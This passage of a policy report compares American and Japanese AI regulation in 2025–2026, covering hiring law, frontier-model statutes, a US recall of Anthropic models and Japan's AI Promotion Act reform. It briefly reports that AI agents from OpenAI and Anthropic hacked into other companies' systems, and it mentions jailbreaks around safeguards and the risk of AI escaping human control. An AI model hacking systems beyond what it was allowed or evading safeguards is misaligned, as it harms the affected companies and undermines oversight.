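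The law never took effect in that form. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then rewrote it in May 2026. The Redline Desk (2026), a legal news briefing, reported that the new version starts on 1 January 2027 and drops the requirement that companies assess risks before using a system. It relies mostly on notifying the people affected and providing remedies after a decision. The rewrite is broader in one respect, because it removes the exemptions for small businesses, banks and health companies. The law's scope now depends heavily on the state attorney general, who must define when software "materially influences" a decision. A narrow definition could exclude a tool that ranks applicants for a recruiter to review.

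An employer that uses such a tool must also obey federal discrimination law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, sex and religion, among other grounds, and separate statutes protect disabled people and workers aged 40 and over. As in Britain, discrimination can be illegal without being deliberate. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, if software rejects far more women than men, the employer has to show that the selection method is related to the job and necessary to the business.

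In April 2025 Trump told federal agencies to give disparate-impact discrimination cases low priority, but rejected applicants can still sue. In the best-known case, Derek Mobley sued Workday, a company that supplies hiring software, rather than the employers who had rejected him. A federal judge in California let the claim proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. If courts accept that theory more widely, American suppliers will carry some of the risk that British law leaves mostly with employers.

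State and local rules add duties that depend on where the job is. New York City requires an independent bias audit every year for tools that substantially assist or replace an employer's judgement. Illinois requires employers to tell applicants when they use AI in hiring decisions. A company hiring in several US states may therefore face more kinds of AI rules than one hiring in Britain, even though the federal government opposes such rules.

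### California, New York and frontier developers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of frontier models. SB 53 was signed in September 2025, and the RAISE Act was signed that December and later amended to resemble SB 53.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Training threshold | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
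| Revenue threshold for the full duties | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Time to report a serious safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Large developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. In California, they must also publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release the model, including a summary of their risk assessments. Neither state requires them to get approval before release.

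Both laws cover fewer developers than the EU's rules for models with systemic risk, whose computing threshold is a tenth as high. The revenue threshold spares start-ups, which partly addresses Vance's point about incumbents. The penalties are also far smaller. A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover could owe the EU up to $600 million for a breach, compared with up to $1 million in California.

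### The June order and the recall of Anthropic's models

The federal government changed course in 2026 because of cybersecurity concerns. In April, Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was unusually good at hacking. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026).

Under the order, officials design a classified test of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

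The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that under a voluntary system, developers might decline to take part, the definition might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks.

Ten days after signing the order, the administration also used compulsion. On 12 June, the Commerce Department issued a directive barring all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. To comply, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone.

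The government did not publish the directive. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it understood the concern to be a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that recalling a model over such a narrow weakness would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied across the industry. Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, but outsiders could not check the government's case either. The company still accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

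On 30 June Anthropic announced, in a notice reproduced by Willison (2026), that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls. By then OpenAI had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. OpenAI launched the model broadly only after the administration gave what the news site Axios called the green light on 8 July.

### Is this licensing?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published in the online legal publication Lawfare, that the arrangement is a de facto licensing system. The administration had still not released the framework required by the June order, so the public did not know which models it covered or who had access to it. It was also unclear whether developers could still share models with foreign governments, which matters to Britain's AI Security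 Institute.

Conner had made the fuller case in August, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He wrote that no single step amounts to a licence, but that together the steps let the president decide what standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can use it. After the action against Anthropic, other developers have good reason to agree to "voluntary" requests. Secrecy makes abuse easier, since a president could favour a political ally or a company in which he had invested. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions on models, with public disclosure and a right to go to court.

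The argument also has support on the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the order set up involuntary preapproval in practice. AEI, a free-market think tank, warned that vetting models would move America towards the European approach it had rightly criticised. That comparison is unfair to the EU, whose AI Act lets developers release general-purpose models without prior approval.

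The administration bases its position on the order's explicit denial of any licensing requirement. The denial has some legal weight. Just Security, a law and policy site, noted that a mandatory permit system would need authority from Congress and that courts would quickly block one that lacked it. OpenAI also agreed to its limited launch.

Conner's description of how the system works is persuasive, but the word "licensing" may make it sound more orderly than it is. A real licensing law would give developers published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal, whereas American developers have had to guess what the government will accept.

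Trump has continued to reject regulation in principle. In early November 2026 he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. On 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations*. The two remarks are consistent if "guardrails" means measures that companies accept and the president can adjust, and "regulation" means a law that binds both the companies and the president.

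### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new name for AI, fits that distinction. Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to it on 29 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The companies promised to work with independent auditors and to try to stop their systems from hacking "in unintended ways", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). A poll that month had found that 73% of Americans worried that AI companies were not doing enough to prevent serious harm.

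The one-page accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reported that it calls for four layers of controls, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and leaves room for future laws. Amodei described it as only "a start". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were now "accepting responsibility" for safety.

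On 3 December the government's AI task force met the accord's signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI). They agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and set January dates for standards on internal controls and for board reviews (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The deadlines make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promise, but the accord sets no penalty for breaking it.

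### Releasing a frontier model in the United States

If one of these companies plans to release a very capable general-purpose model in early 2027 and training it took more than 10^26 operations, the company must publish a safety report under California law and report serious incidents to both California and New York. A frontier model trained with less computing would not be subject to those duties, although the EU's might still apply.

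No federal law requires the company to show the model to the government, but it would probably do so if the model were good at hacking, and delay or narrow the launch if officials asked. The June order defines covered models by their cyber capabilities alone, so a model that is poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might fall outside the framework. The EU's rules for systemic risk cover both dangers. But the company could also face a US export-control directive after release, and no published standard specifies what would trigger one.

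## Japan's AI Promotion Act and the plan to add penalties

Unlike Britain, Japan has passed a law dedicated to AI. The AI Promotion Act of 2025 covers every sector, as the EU's law does, but its main aim is to get Japan to develop and use more AI. It directs companies to cooperate with the government but sets no penalty for refusing. By November 2026, some companies had refused, and the government was preparing a bill with binding duties for providers of the most capable AI.

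### How Japan chose a light-touch law

In February 2024 four lawyers and a law professor, volunteers from a working group of the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, drafted a much tougher law. *責任あるAIの推進のための法的ガバナンスに関する素案* (2024), by Tonomura, Okada and colleagues, proposed that the government designate the developers of certain large general-purpose models and give them seven duties, including having outsiders test safety in high-risk areas, protecting unreleased models from theft, and sharing information about risks with the government. Developers would also report regularly on their compliance, and officials could inspect them. Those that broke the reporting rules or defied an order would face fines or criminal penalties.

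The drafters took the seven duties from voluntary commitments that American AI companies had made to the White House in 2023. They also adopted the EU's method of stating general requirements in law and having industry bodies write the detailed standards.

They also described two ways Japan might suffer if it alone had no law. In the first, a company from a country outside the main international agreements launches a powerful model in Japan, and the government knows nothing about the model's training data or security. In the second, an American model causes serious trouble, and its developer answers American and European regulators first because they have legal powers, so Japan gets less information and gets it later.

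Two months later the party's own *AIホワイトペーパー 2024* called for voluntary action, supported by soft law and only the minimum necessary binding law. The government was still undecided, and in May 2024 its AI Strategy Team proposed in *「AI制度に関する考え方」について* (2024) to study whether developers of high-impact models needed legal duties on disclosure and internal controls. Bodies such as Japan's AI Safety Institute, founded that February, could work out the details with industry, while small, low-risk developers would stay unregulated. The team thought sensible rules could encourage people to use AI, but worried that compliance costs would discourage companies and that foreign developers might ignore Japanese law.

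The decision came in February 2025, in *中間とりまとめ* (2025), the interim report of the AI Strategy Council and its study group. The report recommended relying on existing laws and guidelines, with a new law mainly to coordinate policy and support government investigations. Two weeks earlier, Trump had rescinded Biden's executive order on AI, which the May 2024 paper had used as evidence that the United States, like the EU, was putting legal duties on developers of large models. This removed one of the two main foreign examples, though the interim report mentions the withdrawal without giving it as a reason.

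Slow uptake of AI was one of the stated reasons for caution about new rules. Only 9.1% of individuals in Japan had used generative AI, compared with 46.3% in the United States and 56.3% in China. Among companies, 46.8% used it at work, compared with 72.7% in Germany and 84.7% in the United States. The council and study group feared that new rules would widen the gap, partly because Japanese companies tend to be so careful about compliance that they might hold back more than the law required.

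They also argued that guidelines can change as fast as the technology, and that existing laws already deal with most of the harms. Their report includes a table of AI risks and the Japanese laws that apply to each, which lists no law for the risk that humans lose control of a very advanced AI.

Public distrust was another reason for acting, though it was a weaker argument for the chosen solution. In an international survey quoted in the report, only 13% of Japanese respondents thought current rules were enough to make AI safe to use, the lowest share of the 17 countries surveyed, and 77% wanted regulation. The council and study group hoped transparency and government investigations would reassure people. They wanted to reserve binding rules for problems that companies could not be expected to solve voluntarily.

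Japan also helped write an international code of conduct for developers of advanced AI systems. The code came out of the Hiroshima AI Process, which Japan launched as G7 chair in 2023 and which also produced principles for everyone who works with AI. The code is voluntary. Developers who follow it are expected to identify and deal with risks before and after release, and they can publish reports on how they follow it through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. The interim report recommended basing Japan's own guidelines on the Hiroshima Process, which made them easier to defend abroad than purely national rules.

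### What the Act says

Parliament passed the Act on 28 May 2025, less than four months after the interim report, and the Act took full effect on 1 September. The table summarises its main provisions, using the official English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025).

| Provision | What it does |
|---|---|
| Articles 1 to 3 | Set the purpose and principles, including competitive industry, transparency to prevent misuse, and a leading role for Japan in international cooperation |
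| Article 7 | Asks businesses to try to use AI actively, and requires them to cooperate with government measures |
| Article 13 | Requires the government to write guidelines in line with international norms |
| Article 16 | Requires the government to gather information, study cases where misuse of AI has harmed people's rights, and give guidance and advice |
| Article 18 | Requires a Basic Plan for AI, approved by the cabinet |
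| Articles 19 to 28 | Create an AI Strategic Headquarters, chaired by the prime minister, with all other ministers as members |
| Review clause | Requires the government to review how the Act is working, and to change policy if necessary |

Most of these provisions bind the government. Article 7 is the main one for companies, and it covers any business that builds, sells or uses AI, including a firm whose staff write emails with a chatbot. Companies need only "endeavor" to use AI to become more efficient, but they "must cooperate" with the government.

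The government issued its non-binding guidelines under Article 13 on 19 December 2025. According to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026), they list ten things to consider, such as fairness, safety and privacy, and five areas where businesses should act. Under them, companies should manage AI risks at senior level, explain where training data came from as far as is reasonable, guard against criminal misuse, plan for breakdowns, and talk to the people whose data they use. The AI Guidelines for Business, a longer and more practical set that predates the Act, were updated by two ministries in March 2026 to cover AI agents and robots. Another expert group has been revising the risk section of the business guidelines since August, but the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, in *AIリスク見直しのWG、3回の会合で分類案へ* (2026), reported that officials had withheld their briefing papers for all three of the group's meetings.

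The first Basic Plan, of December 2025, was meant to make Japan the easiest country in the world for developing and using AI. The government intends to revise the plan every year for now. In the second plan, approved in July 2026, it already promised to use Article 16 more actively and to keep reviewing the Act.

### What happens when a company ignores advice

If an AI service leaks personal data, the government can investigate and advise the provider to fix the problem. If the provider does nothing, the Act gives the government no power to fine it, inspect its offices or order it to stop. The provider may be breaking its duty to cooperate, but the Act has no means of enforcing that duty.

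Officials could still put pressure on the company. One Asia Lawyers cites press reports that the government was considering publicly naming companies in some cases, which could damage a firm that depends on public trust. Parliamentary committees told the government to protect trade secrets and not to demand too much information. If the leak breaks data protection law, the privacy regulator can act under its own, stronger powers.

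The Act does not say whether it applies to companies abroad. The responsible minister told parliament that it covers foreign companies that do business with people in Japan, for example by offering a service in Japanese. But a duty that carries no penalty is even harder to enforce when the company has no office in Japan.

### Screening applicants under Japanese law

Article 7 requires an employer that ranks job applicants with AI, and the company that supplies the software, to cooperate with the government. The guidelines encourage them to check the tool for unfair bias and to be open about how it works. The Act does not require them to test the tool before use, register it or tell applicants about it.

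Their binding duties come from older laws. The Equal Employment Opportunity Act bans sex discrimination in recruitment, and other statutes protect disabled applicants and restrict age limits. The AI Strategy Team also cited the Labour Standards Act, which bans discrimination based on nationality or creed. But Japan's Supreme Court held in 1973 that this ban covers working conditions after hiring, so it gives rejected applicants little protection.

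Japanese law is also weaker on unintended discrimination. In Britain and the United States, an employer might have to justify using software that marks down applicants for gaps in employment, because this may disadvantage mothers. Japan's rule on indirect sex discrimination covers only a short list of practices set by the labour ministry, such as requirements on height or willingness to relocate, so it probably wouldn't cover such software.

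Data protection law has already proved useful. In 2019 the company behind the job site Rikunabi was selling employers scores that predicted whether students would turn down a job offer. The privacy regulator formally told the company to correct its handling of personal data, and the company scrapped the service. The case mainly concerned consent and the use of data, so it is less helpful to an applicant who is ranked inaccurately using data the employer obtained properly.

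In 2024 the AI Strategy Team saw no need for new rules on AI in hiring, because it was only assisting human recruiters. The team gave the example of AI-screened video interviews, in which a person checked every rejection. It accepted that Japan would have to consider new rules if AI began to replace human judgement. The EU is stricter and treats a tool that ranks applicants as high-risk even when a recruiter can override it.

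### The case for the Act and the case against it

The best argument for the Act is that it let Japan start early and learn as it went. Within months, the government had a coordinating body, a duty to investigate and a legal basis for its guidelines, without first having to define safe AI. Parliamentary committees had asked it to consider tougher, risk-based rules if existing law could not handle new dangers. One Asia Lawyers therefore sees the Act as a basis for later regulation and warns companies not to assume they can ignore it.

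The design is weak because it depends on the cooperation of companies the government may need to investigate. Most generative AI used in Japan comes from foreign providers, whose managers may worry more about U.S. and EU authorities than about advice from the Japanese government. Article 16 also focuses on cases where AI has already harmed someone's rights, which is too late for a model that could help with a major cyberattack. Industry-specific laws do not fill this gap because they mostly cover how AI is used, not how the underlying models are developed.

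It is too early to say whether the Act has encouraged people to use AI. In October 2026, a government panel heard that only 8.9% of organisations in health and social care and 12.4% in transport and logistics had adopted generative AI, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026). These figures do not show that the Act has failed, because cost and a lack of skills can also slow adoption. But they suggest that avoiding strict rules is not enough to get organisations in these sectors to use AI.

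### Companies that did not cooperate

On 28 October 2026, a seven-member Cabinet Office working group began reviewing the Act. Three of its members, the lawyers Keiji Tonomura and Atsushi Okada and the law professor Naoto Ikegai, had helped write the rejected 2024 draft.

Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) reported that some members said voluntary information-gathering under Article 16 worked only in some areas, and that it might be time to make some disclosure compulsory. They also asked whether the government could demand reports when harm was likely but had not yet occurred. Other members did not want the Act to take over problems that existing laws could handle, and warned that vague rules would deter companies unsure whether they were covered.

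In its draft outline of 18 November, the working group said more bluntly that some companies had not cooperated with the government's inquiries under Article 16, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026). The outline does not name the companies or the inquiries, so it is hard to tell how serious the refusals were. Some companies may have had good reasons, such as protecting trade secrets. Even so, the second scenario of 2024 had assumed that American developers would voluntarily share at least some information in normal times, and the government could not count on every company to do so.

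### The reform plan of November 2026

The government outlined its bill on 27 November. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026), reprinted from the Japanese news agency Jiji Press, says that providers of advanced AI services would have to take measures against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. The government could make recommendations, issue orders and punish companies that disobeyed the orders. *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), on the Chinese portal Sina, cites a report by another Japanese agency, Kyodo, that the bill was also a response to the threat of AI going out of control.

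The working group's draft of 18 November would limit the plan to very capable AI that poses certain extreme risks: misuse for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive attacks, and unexpected behaviour that causes serious disruption. A provider would be covered if its AI could play a central role in causing such harm. Specialised services with little potential to do so might be exempt. The group also advised against automatically giving the same duties to companies that only build someone else's model into their products, because the original provider is better placed to make the model safe.

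The rules would cover foreign services if people in Japan used them to a certain extent. The group considered this a matter of fairness as well as safety, since rules that bound only Japanese companies would put them at a disadvantage.

The plan relies on indirect penalties. If officials found a provider's safeguards inadequate, they could recommend improvements and then order them, and the provider would risk a penalty for defying the government rather than for the poor safeguards themselves. Refusing to provide required reports could also lead to a penalty. The draft is less clear about whether ignoring a recommendation could be penalized. One passage suggests it could, but the draft's list of legal provisions mentions only breaches of orders and reporting duties.

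Indirect penalties suit a technology whose risks are hard to define in advance, because the government must tell a company what to do before punishing it for not complying. But officials have to notice a problem before they can order a company to fix it. A developer that skipped precautions and caused a disaster might escape punishment under the AI law if it reported the incident promptly and obeyed every order.

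Noticing problems will require expertise, and the group wants to expand the role of Japan's AI Safety Institute, which already evaluates models and writes testing guidance. The group has not said how much the role would grow or whether the institute could demand access to models.

The size of the penalties is uncertain. Faisal (2026), in *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth*, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000), prison terms of up to a year and on-site inspections. The Jiji report gives no amounts, and the draft of 18 November set none. If Faisal's figure is right, the maximum fine would be lower than California's $1 million per violation and far below the EU's. A large developer would probably worry more about a public order or an inspection than about the fine.

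The working group's draft mentions that EU and Californian laws already put duties on AI developers, and its background papers compare those laws' computing thresholds and fines. The group also wants Japan's rules to fit with foreign ones, so that global companies do not have to do the same work twice. But it says a cross-sector law on AI risks in general would be inappropriate. It would leave everything outside the few extreme risks it targets to existing laws and guidelines, so nothing would change for the employer with the ranking tool.

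### What the companies asked for

On 11 November the working group heard from six companies, three Japanese and three American. Nihon Jiji Shimbun describes the written requests of three of them.

Anthropic's Japanese branch went furthest in supporting regulation. It said that voluntary efforts were not enough and backed binding rules for frontier developers, including incident reports and a risk report every six months. It also wanted governments to accept each other's model evaluations, and wanted Japan to count Hiroshima Process reports towards any legal duty. In 2025, a parliamentary committee had made a similar request about the Hiroshima reports.

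Google urged Japan not to impose duties that apply before release. It wanted incident reports limited to cases such as those that had caused serious harm in Japan. It also wanted safety standards to apply to every provider, regardless of size, nationality or whether its model could be downloaded. SB Intuitions, an AI developer owned by the Japanese company SoftBank, wanted limits on what the government could demand, protection for trade secrets, and rules that worked equally well against providers abroad.

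The draft reflects many of these requests, especially on trade secrets, duplicate reporting and foreign providers. It is harder to reconcile with Google's view of incident reports, because the working group wants the government to be able to collect information when serious harm is likely. A rule limited to harm that has already happened would repeat one of the weaknesses of Article 16.

### Releasing a frontier model in Japan

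The table compares what an American developer of a very capable general-purpose model faces now with what it would face under the working group's plan.

| | Present Act | Reform plan |
|---|---|---|
| Safety measures | Voluntary guidelines | Legal duty to guard against the specified risks |
| Serious incident | Duty to cooperate if the government investigates | Duty to report it |
| Request for information | Duty to cooperate, with no penalty for refusing | Penalty for refusing a required report |
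| Unsafe model | Guidance and advice | Recommendation, then an order with a penalty for defying it |

Under the current Act, a developer can release a model without telling the Japanese government. It would probably still not need approval under the plan, but the working group has not yet decided how the rules should apply to research and development before a service launches. A duty to make a model safe could require testing before release, or only fixing problems afterwards.

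The developer also cannot be sure whether its model would be covered, because the group has set no threshold. One member pointed out that developers will need less and less computing power to build capable models, so a threshold based on computing power alone would miss some dangerous ones. A threshold based on what a model can do would be more accurate, but the developer might not know whether its model was covered until someone had tested it.

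A large American developer with an office in Tokyo and Japanese customers would find it hard to ignore an order. An order would be much harder to enforce against a company that has no staff in Japan and publishes its model for anyone to download. The working group has discussed such models, including ones whose developer is unknown, but its draft gives no specific way to deal with them.
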